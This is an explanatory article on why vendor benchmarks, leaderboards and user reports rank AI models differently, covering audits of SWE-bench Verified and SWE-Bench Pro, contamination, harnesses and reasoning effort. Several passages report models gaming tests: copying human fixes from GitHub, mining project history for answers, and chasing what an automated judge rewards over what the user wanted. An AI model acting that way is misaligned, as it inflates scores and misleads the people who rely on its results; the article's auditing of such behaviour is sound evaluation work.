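# Why users, community leaderboards and vendor benchmarks rank AI models differently

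## What model comparisons measure and how they are made

Large language models are programs, trained on huge amounts of text and code, that answer questions, write software and increasingly operate other programs. Several companies sell them, and new versions appear every few weeks. People choosing one for coding, 3D modelling or interface design will find three kinds of ranking: developers' published scores, website leaderboards based on public votes, and users' accounts of their own experience. These often rank the same models differently.

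In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that merges the results of many tests into one number per model. The index is kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's staff also gave six models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, but Fable came out clearly ahead of Astra. Both results came from Epoch AI, so a vendor's bias can't be the whole explanation for the difference, and both may well be right.

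### How each ranking comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A typical coding task consists of a program's source code, a description of a bug, and a set of tests that the model doesn't see. The model edits the code, a script runs the tests, and the task counts as solved if all the tests pass. SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source projects, works this way. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved, so 350 out of 500 gives 70%.

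Even a simple pass rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task every time it tries. With one try per task, its pass rate will be about 50%. If the tester allows four tries and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the expected rate is $1 - (1/2)^4$, or about 94%.

An index pools many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* rests on the assumption that one underlying quantity, general capability, drives a model's results everywhere. For each benchmark Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links capability to the expected score, roughly

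$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ the steepness of its curve. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand: the fit infers them from the many cases where several models took the same benchmarks. The scale itself is arbitrary (Epoch AI pinned two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150), so only the differences mean anything. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, which is why a benchmark that every model almost aces says little about which model is better. The method also needs scores between 0 and 1, and for that reason Epoch AI leaves out ratings that come from votes.

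Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before the site reveals which models they were. This choice is called a pairwise vote. From many such votes, the site computes a score for each model. The gap between two models' scores indicates the share of comparisons that one should win against the other. There is no answer key. Visitors decide what to ask and what "better" means, and they may disagree about both.

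User reports are people's own accounts of how well a model did on tasks they chose. Most are informal, and when the user picks both the prompts and the criteria for judging the answers, the exercise is called a vibe-test. Some of these accounts are hard to express as a score. On his personal blog, the software developer Armin Ronacher calls GPT-6 Astra (the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra) incredibly impressive and barely criticizes it, yet says he does not know how to work with it for actual software engineering. A pass rate doesn't measure how well a model fits someone's way of working, which may be what a buyer most needs to know.

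Other user tests are much more formal and have written criteria. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI built the test in the opening example. Epoch AI collected tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded each output against a rubric, a checklist of what they would expect from a human colleague. A model's score is the share of the checklist that its output satisfies, and only 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over.

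### The model and the software around it

All of these methods test a model together with the software around it. A language model takes in text or images and produces text. To fix a bug, it also needs software, called a harness, that opens files, runs commands, passes back the results, keeps notes and lets it try again. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses that programmers can use directly, while benchmark testers often write their own.

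A result's configuration includes the exact model version, the harness, the reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it answers), any other settings, and the company whose computers host the model. Readers of a ranking usually see only a name like "Fable 5.2", which stands for one configuration out of many.

### Two things called "self-reported"

People use "self-reported" for developers' figures and for users' accounts alike, although the two have little in common beyond the lack of a referee.

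A developer-reported score is a benchmark result that the company behind the model measured and published. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, gives a typical example from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which models operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times came from simulations. Such figures are precise, and an outsider with access to the same benchmark and settings could try to reproduce them. But the company that profits from a high score also chose the benchmark, the settings and the comparison model, which here was another of its own.

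A developer-reported score can be accurate despite that interest. But developers know best how to get good results from their own models, so the score can show how a model performs at its best without predicting well what a customer will get with the default settings.

Most users have no financial stake in which model sells, and they know their own work. Their biases come from habit, loyalty, tools built around one model, and knowing which model they are looking at. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, first discloses a preference for Claude and runs an entire agent, a system that works through tasks on its own, on Anthropic's models, but still rates GPT-6 Astra a level above them. That judgement deserves somewhat more weight because it goes against the writer's own preference, though it is based on one person's experience with one setup.

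### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Suppose a designer asks a model for the same settings page on five days and gets three good pages and two broken ones. A test based on the first page alone would be unreliable, whether that page was good or broken.

Validity is how well a test measures what the tester wants to measure. Suppose a team wants code that colleagues can maintain, but its test checks only whether the program runs. If a model scores 90% on every run with code that nobody on the team can follow, the test is perfectly reliable but doesn't measure maintainability.

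In practice, testers tend to give up realism to grade many answers consistently, or the reverse. A script can grade thousands of answers in exactly the same way, but only on tasks where it can recognise a good answer. Hong and colleagues list this limit as one reason benchmark scores overstate real usefulness. Another is that developers sometimes train a model to the benchmark, which raises its score more than its skill. Epoch AI's own test is more realistic because models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. But each task takes more work to evaluate, so a tester with a fixed budget can afford fewer of them.

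### Five reasons why two rankings disagree

Two rankings of the same models can differ because the testers used different configurations, set different tasks, applied different criteria of quality, ran too few trials, or reported their results selectively. Both rankings can be correct if the difference comes from configuration, tasks or criteria, because they measure different things. Too few trials and selective reporting are errors, and they make at least one of the rankings misleading even about what it was meant to measure.

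Reasoning effort is the easiest part of a configuration to overlook. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Fable 5.2 leads the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis when the tester sets its effort to "max", but the leading models all tie at 62 at the lower "xhigh" setting. Both results are valid, and the useful one for a reader is the one measured at the setting they would pay for.

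Safety filters can have a similar effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when outside testers ran the earlier Claude Fable 5 through its programming interface, the model's safeguards flagged some prompts and returned a refusal. Testers could pass those prompts to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, or mark the tasks as failed. Artificial Analysis saw the handover to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. So one published score for "Fable 5" might count refusals as failures, while another might include answers from Opus 4.8.

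The choice of tasks matters most when models have uneven strengths. Suppose a test is half mathematics and half coding. Model A scores 90% on mathematics and 60% on coding, while model B scores 70% and 80%. Both average 75%, but a programmer will find B much better, and both assessments are correct. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits Epoch AI's index by subject and finds a similar pattern in real models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

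Whoever builds a benchmark also has to decide which kinds of work to include, and there is no neutral way to do that. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test of the most advanced models should concentrate on the fields where those models will have the most impact. Its benchmark, GDPx, therefore includes chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, but the article's subtitle describes it as bad at software engineering, so a programmer who looked only at the overall ranking would miss the finding most relevant to their work.

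Even on identical tasks, people may want different things from an answer. A chart can contain every figure that the client asked for and still be too crowded to read, so a grader who checks the figures will score it differently from one who has to publish it. Price can also change a ranking. According to Mowshowitz, in most of the charts that OpenAI released with GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have similar best scores, but OpenAI's models reach any given score for far less money.

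Evaluators sometimes use the same name for different criteria. "Alignment", loosely, is how far a model's behaviour matches what people intend. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind GDPx, gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% on its alignment tasks, about four times Fable 5.2's 9.3%, largely because Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz, who relays that figure, considers the same model "pretty misaligned" because it pursues what an automated judge will reward and loses track of what the user wanted. Both assessments might be accurate, since they concern different behaviour.

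With too few trials, luck can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A solves 70% of some kind of task and model B 60%, and a user tries each on ten tasks drawn at random. If the outcomes are independent, B comes out ahead about one time in four, and the two tie about one time in six, so the user correctly ranks A first only about three times in five. With 500 tasks each, B would come out ahead less than once in a thousand times. The typical error in a pass rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a true rate of 70%, that is about 14 percentage points for ten tasks and 2 points for 500. Chance can also affect Epoch AI's test of its own work. An October round covered only five categories of work, and some of the gap that its staff later found between Fable and Astra could be chance.

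Selective reporting misleads even when every published number is accurate. If two models are equally good and a developer runs both on twenty benchmarks, the developer's model will score higher on about ten of them by chance, and a chart of only those ten will show it winning every time. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra "as always somewhat selected". Some include no competitor, one of the nine benchmarks is OpenAI's own internal one, and the first chart makes Fable 5.2 look expensive, apparently by running it at maximum effort. Epoch AI concedes that the developers' figures in its index may be cherry-picked too. It reduces this bias, but doesn't remove it, by adding its own test runs and results from independently run leaderboards, which are published however well or badly the model does.

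Users also select which experiences get reported, though seldom on purpose. Someone who spends an uneventful afternoon with a new model has little reason to write about it, and readers share the verdicts that surprise them. Ronacher wrote at length about the difficulty of working with GPT-6 Astra because a first remark on the subject had drawn a lot of attention on Twitter. The account may be entirely fair, but a reader who judges a model by counting such posts can't know how many people had no complaints and posted nothing.

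## Benchmark scores published by developers, and what audits of them found

From 2024 until early 2026, the standard coding score in launch announcements came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems in twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI created it with the researchers behind the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using it and advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, it withdrew that advice.

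### One task, from bug report to verdict

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. In a short example with a text variable `a`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The maintainers' fix became the task pylint-4551.

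The model gets the user's report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests then check its changes, called a patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the maintainers' fix and pass after it, so they show whether the patch solves the problem. Those in the second passed both before and after the fix, and they show whether the patch broke anything else.

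The maintainers had put part of their fix into a new function named `get_annotation`, which the user's report never mentions, and their tests import that function by name. If a model writes a good fix but picks another name, or needs no new function, Python stops with an import error before checking the diagram, and the model fails the task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses this as its main example of an overly strict test.

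The maintainers wrote the tests to check their own fix, and the name was fine for that purpose. It became a problem only when a benchmark used the same tests to judge other people's fixes.

OpenAI had tried to exclude such tasks from the 2024 release by having 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and one serious objection was enough to drop it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, but the 500 that OpenAI picked from the rest still included pylint-4551.

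### How much of SWE-bench Verified is flawed

By early 2026, the best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

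They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests depended on details of the original fix, as in pylint-4551. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. For example, sympy-18199 comes from a change that fixed three bugs in one mathematical function. The description covers one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed only the described bug and failed. A further 5.1% had other problems.

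These percentages apply only to the 138 audited tasks, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported 59.4% as the share for the whole benchmark. 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Their flaw rate is probably much lower, since o3 solved them reliably, and a model can't reliably solve a task whose tests reject most correct fixes unless it has already learned what the tests require.

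If those 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The record was already 80.9%, so even a model that was much better at programming could raise it by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, had earlier estimated a lower error rate of 5–10%. They checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved gave 10%.

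Most of the disagreement with OpenAI seems to come from how often reviewers found fault with a task. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, OpenAI's 138 tasks would have contained 48 flawed ones, just under 10% of the benchmark. But a sample of 40 is small, and the true rate among those tasks could easily be between 20% and 50%. Six engineers reviewing each task are also more likely to notice a hidden requirement or raise a doubtful objection.

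Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models from different companies read the description and tests for each of the 500 tasks. Both models judged the tests too strict in 117 tasks, or 23%. On tasks where earlier evidence had already settled whether the tests were too strict, the pair caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. Those were clear cases, and the pair may do worse on borderline ones. Still, a share between a sixth and a quarter fits the evidence better than 5–10%.

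### Models that have seen the answers

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because its bug reports and fixes are public, and half of them date from 2020 or earlier.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

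OpenAI then probed its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, it gave another model, GPT-5, the description, the original fix and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details that the target model could only know from training. A judge model graded how much the target model revealed, and where the result looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

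All three models could reproduce some of the answers. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of one task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, from the task's identifier alone.

OpenAI's probe leaves little doubt that these models had trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from this. OpenAI published examples, not counts for each model. In the probe, GPT-5 had the answers and prompted the models for them over many turns, which doesn't happen in an ordinary test run.

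*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for contamination by checking whether the ten best leaderboard entries solved older tasks more often, as they should if models remember those tasks better. It found no detectable effect. The correlation between a task's year and its solve rate was −0.07, with a margin of error that included zero. This is only mildly reassuring, because all 500 tasks are older than the leading models of 2025, which could have trained on any of them.

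Contamination distorts scores most when tests are also overly strict. The tests for pylint-4551 require the name `get_annotation`, which a model has to guess if it has never seen the fix. A model that has memorized the fix can therefore pass without being better at programming.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages, with more detailed instructions. OpenAI's February checks also found much less contamination in it. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

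In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those 731 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and studied models' failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision; this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and together found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at "about 30%" and retracted its recommendation.

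The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%.

A model that scores 80.3% when about 30% of the tasks are broken must have passed some broken tasks, because it failed only 19.7% of the benchmark. The broken tasks it passed make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark by the agents' count (27.4% broken minus 19.7% failed) and at least 14.4% by the engineers' count. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or remembered fixes could explain others.

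A model can also look up the answer during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark by Scale AI and Reflection AI, found that one leading model had copied the original solution from GitHub, where the projects keep their code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are worth almost 16 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark, which is more than the gap between most competing models.

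### Flaws that lower scores and flaws that raise them

For the new version, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Tasks repaired or removed | Likely effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty grading software or test environment | 247 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 141 | Too low |
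| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Tests miss part of the requested change | 34 | Too high |
| Instructions give away the solution | 22 | Too high |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

For 223 of the tasks, the only specific repair was to the grading files, often just to stop a script from running hundreds of irrelevant tests. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that two thirds of the benchmark was broken.

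Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain. Flaws in the benchmark therefore probably caused most of the best models' earlier failures, although the new version is also easier because its instructions are more explicit and it omits 89 troublesome tasks. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that models may still have memorized the fixes during training.

The table suggests that flaws mostly make models look worse than they are, but it may be skewed because auditors often start from failures, as OpenAI did when it chose tasks that o3 struggled with. Such an audit is likely to find tests that reject correct patches and miss tests that accept wrong ones, because a wrong patch that passes is counted as a success.

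Aggarwal and Hu studied the effect of overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had an AI model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries, and 61% passed. In one task, a user asks for pylint to keep its data in a standard folder and names the location, but the hidden test expects a different folder. All 30 entries failed the original test and passed the loosened one.

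Looser tests accept more patches, correct or not. As a check, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that nobody had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, typically about 9 percentage points. They treat this as an upper limit because some of those patches may be wrong. For example, the loosened folder test would also accept a nonsensical location.

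*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. Some tests covered code that the original tests never reached, and others were designed to catch plausible but wrong patches that the models had invented. An earlier method, *UTBoost* (2025), had identified 26 tasks with insufficient tests, while *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for about half of the 500. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about a fifth) failed the stronger ones. The top entry's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell from first place to fifth.

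Programmers could reasonably disagree with some of these verdicts, and the benchmark's score depends on them. In one task, Yu and colleagues count 25 patches as wrong because they work when a database password is text but not when it is a number. Yet the request, as they summarise it, was only to reorganise some code, with no mention of numeric passwords. Someone applying Aggarwal and Hu's standard might call the new test overly strict.

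### When the order of models changes

A flaw that affects every model equally changes the scores but not the ranking. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible, and model A solves 90% of the others while model B solves 80%. A scores 81% and B scores 72%. Removing the impossible tasks raises the scores to 90% and 80%, and A stays ahead.

A flaw in a benchmark can change the order of the models if they react to it differently. One model may have trained on the fix, guess the original programmer's habits better, or be more inclined to look for the answer. In SWE-Bench Pro, a project's stored history sometimes contained the later fix. According to a talk summary published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from project history in 25% of the examined trials and Opus 4.7 in 18%. The average for Gemini models was about 1%, and the speaker observed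 no such attempts by GPT models. The summary does not give the number of trials, and the attempts may not have succeeded. But with differences this large, an unblocked leak could favour one company's models over another's.

The ranking is also fragile because the leading entries are close. Liu and colleagues found that the top two entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed only on the other 164.

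Liu and colleagues compared neighbours in the ranking using only the tasks that one solved and the other didn't. There were typically about 61 of these, split 31 to 30, as one would expect from coin tosses. They found no statistically significant difference between any two neighbours in the top 30.

Regrading changed the rank of 28 of the 30 entries in Aggarwal and Hu's study, by up to ten places, and of all 30 in Yu and colleagues' study. Because the whole top 30 lay within about 44 tasks of each other, many of the original ranks were separated by too few tasks to be meaningful.

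### Scores that outsiders can't check

Developers sometimes mention contamination in the small print. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites the April 2026 launch of GPT-5.5, where an asterisk beside the SWE-Bench Pro score led to a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release, Anthropic disclosed that its screening had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version as possibly memorised. Such notes are of some use, but a buyer can't tell from them how many points memorisation added to a score.

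Companies also publish results from benchmarks that nobody else has seen. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for competitors and did not disclose what the tasks were or how it had vetted them. Anthropic similarly reported results from an internal coding evaluation that compared Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used its own CursorBench to promote its Composer 2.5 model.

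Developers have a good reason to keep benchmark tasks private, since models can't train on tasks that have never been released. OpenAI argues for more privately written benchmarks on these grounds. But outsiders can't check private benchmarks for bad tests. Because SWE-bench Verified's tasks are public, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, could run an AI auditor on them, and it independently flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 as major problems. Customers can't find out whether Expert-SWE, which is private, contains a test like pylint-4551's.

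A secret benchmark may still be good evidence that a company's new model is better than its old one, if the company has kept the benchmark out of training and the tests in it are sound. But it is of little use for choosing between companies. OpenAI's audits have a similar weakness, because OpenAI published its conclusions without the verdict on each task. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a public audit record.

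### Auditors with something to gain

OpenAI sells models that compete on the benchmarks it has judged. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, because contamination can make rival models, especially open ones, look better than they are. OpenAI's July retraction of its support for SWE-Bench Pro drew sharper criticism. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese repost of social media commentary, relays the complaint that OpenAI turned against the benchmark just after Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 on it.

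The timing proves little, because having five engineers review each of 286 tasks takes a while, and OpenAI had probably begun the audit before it knew that result. But OpenAI could choose when to publish, and it had less reason to question the benchmark while its own models were winning.

The findings don't depend on trusting OpenAI. It criticised a benchmark it had helped to create and used its own model as the first example of contamination. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, flagged 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, close to the OpenAI engineers' 34.1%. But they had no human-checked set of sound tasks from that benchmark, so nobody knows how often their method wrongly flags sound tasks there. Dan and colleagues, whose team includes one of the original benchmark's creators, had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults and still found a great deal to repair.

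Other critics also have a stake in the results. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the company Datacurve had found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro trials it reviewed. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, at the time. DeepSWE's creators wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, as OpenAI now recommends, but some of the instructions are still ambiguous. *TestJack* (2026) classes the instructions of 29 tasks (25.7%) as underspecified because they leave out at least one requirement that most of the passing models then skipped.

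### The case for using these scores

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, and the same patch should get the same verdict whoever runs the tests. Nobody can favour a familiar brand or reward a confident explanation. People still had to decide what the tests should check, as the dispute over numeric passwords shows, but they decided once and applied the same tests to every model.

Outsiders can also repeat a published result or run a benchmark under stricter rules. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro using OpenAI's own harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes runs without network access or the project's later history, so that a model can't look up the human fix.

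Critics could find the benchmarks' flaws, measure them and propose repairs because the tasks and tests were public. No one can check a user's impression of a model in this way. The research organisation METR (2026), which had project maintainers review patches that passed the tests, also stresses that it does not consider benchmarks useless for comparing models.

The scores are most trustworthy when the differences between models are large. Liu and colleagues ran their comparison on the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, and could tell 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs apart. The revised SWE-Bench Pro can also separate models if the tasks are hard enough. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash practically tie on 591 of its tasks, but on the 51 hardest, Astra solves 46 and Gemini 30. Dan and colleagues chose those 51 partly because several models had failed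 them, which may exaggerate the gap. A buyer with difficult code to maintain would still learn more from that gap than from a one-point lead on the full benchmark.

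## When the user and the benchmark run different systems

A benchmark with sound tasks and fair tests can still mislead a buyer if the tester ran a different system from the one the buyer will use. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, but it scored 70.3% in another run. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two runs used the same model with different harnesses.

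### Two harnesses for the same games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, doesn't tell models the rules or the goal of a game. A model has to work them out by making moves and seeing what changes on a grid. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with human players. A model that forgets what earlier moves showed will do badly, and the harnesses differ mainly in how much they let a model remember.

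ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, this harness condenses it, a step called compaction.

OpenAI had argued for such a change in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which threw away the model's reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%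 to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one company so that comparisons stay fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features. Treating every model the same way can still favour one company. For example, a harness that saves only written notes will favour a company that trains its models to keep such notes over one that trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning.

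ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, with good reason. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter tests a model with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what most customers buy.

The harness can also change which model wins. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% on the Standard harness. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, Astra leads by 100% to 97.7%. That page doesn't name the harness, but its figures for Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores, so Fable's figure probably comes from the adapter too. Argon gains the most of the three, from 49.8% to 97.5%.

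Mixing the harnesses also exaggerates progress over time. The *Results* page lists GPT-5.6's July score on the official harness, 7.78%, in the same column as the autumn models' adapter scores. OpenAI opened its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9%, an apparent gain of 92 points in two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that Astra scored 62.7% on the official harness. That score is still 55 points higher than GPT-5.6's, so the better model accounts for more of the rise than the change of harness does.

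Companies that make harnesses also have an interest in this. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's result in the company's own harness with its official 30.16%. The official score comes from games that ARC Prize keeps hidden. If Strands Agents used the public games, some of the difference may come from easier or more familiar tasks, since GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on the public games. The result still suggests that the official score was a poor measure of what Opus 5 could do with better software around it.

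### Reasoning effort

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for that model at six levels of reasoning effort. The results show how much the effect of one setting can depend on another.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
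| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, raising effort from low to max more than triples the score. With the adapter, the same change adds less than a point, and "high" scores best. Someone who read only the Standard column would conclude that maximum effort is essential, and might pay for it in a product where it makes almost no difference.

More reasoning effort doesn't always cost more, either. The Standard run cost about $26,000 at max effort, but almost $50,000 with no reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model that hasn't understood a game probably wastes a lot of moves, and every move costs money.

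Published rankings often use the highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 "at their top effort settings".

### Apps, programming interfaces and hidden instructions

ChatGPT and Codex both retain reasoning and use compaction. A company that builds its own product on the same model may get neither if it uses OpenAI's older programming interface, which OpenAI advises against. Its customers could then find GPT-5.6 Sol forgetful while ChatGPT users do not, and both descriptions of the model would be accurate.

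OpenAI also recommends that people compare models using tests with these settings on. That would help OpenAI's scores, but it would also make the tests more relevant to people who use ChatGPT or Codex.

Apps give the model a system prompt, instructions that come before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that told the model to write less. The company had tested the change for weeks and found no problems, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. A benchmark run through the programming interface, without Claude Code's system prompt, could not have shown the drop.

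Sometimes even the model differs. For example, Meta entered a chat-tuned version of Llama 4 on Arena that was different from the one it released to the public.

### The same open-weight model on different hosts

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, so other companies can run the model and sell access to it. Customers tend to pick a host by price and speed, and may assume the model will give the same answers on every host.

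In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a set of competition mathematics problems across a range of hosts. Several hosts scored 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure's software had ignored the request for high reasoning effort and used medium instead. Nobody could have told from the answers alone that the model's weights were not at fault.

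Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight Kimi K2 models, built a public test for this kind of problem. It focuses on tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to make other software do something, such as search a database. That software can't use a call that breaks the required format. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot AI's own service.

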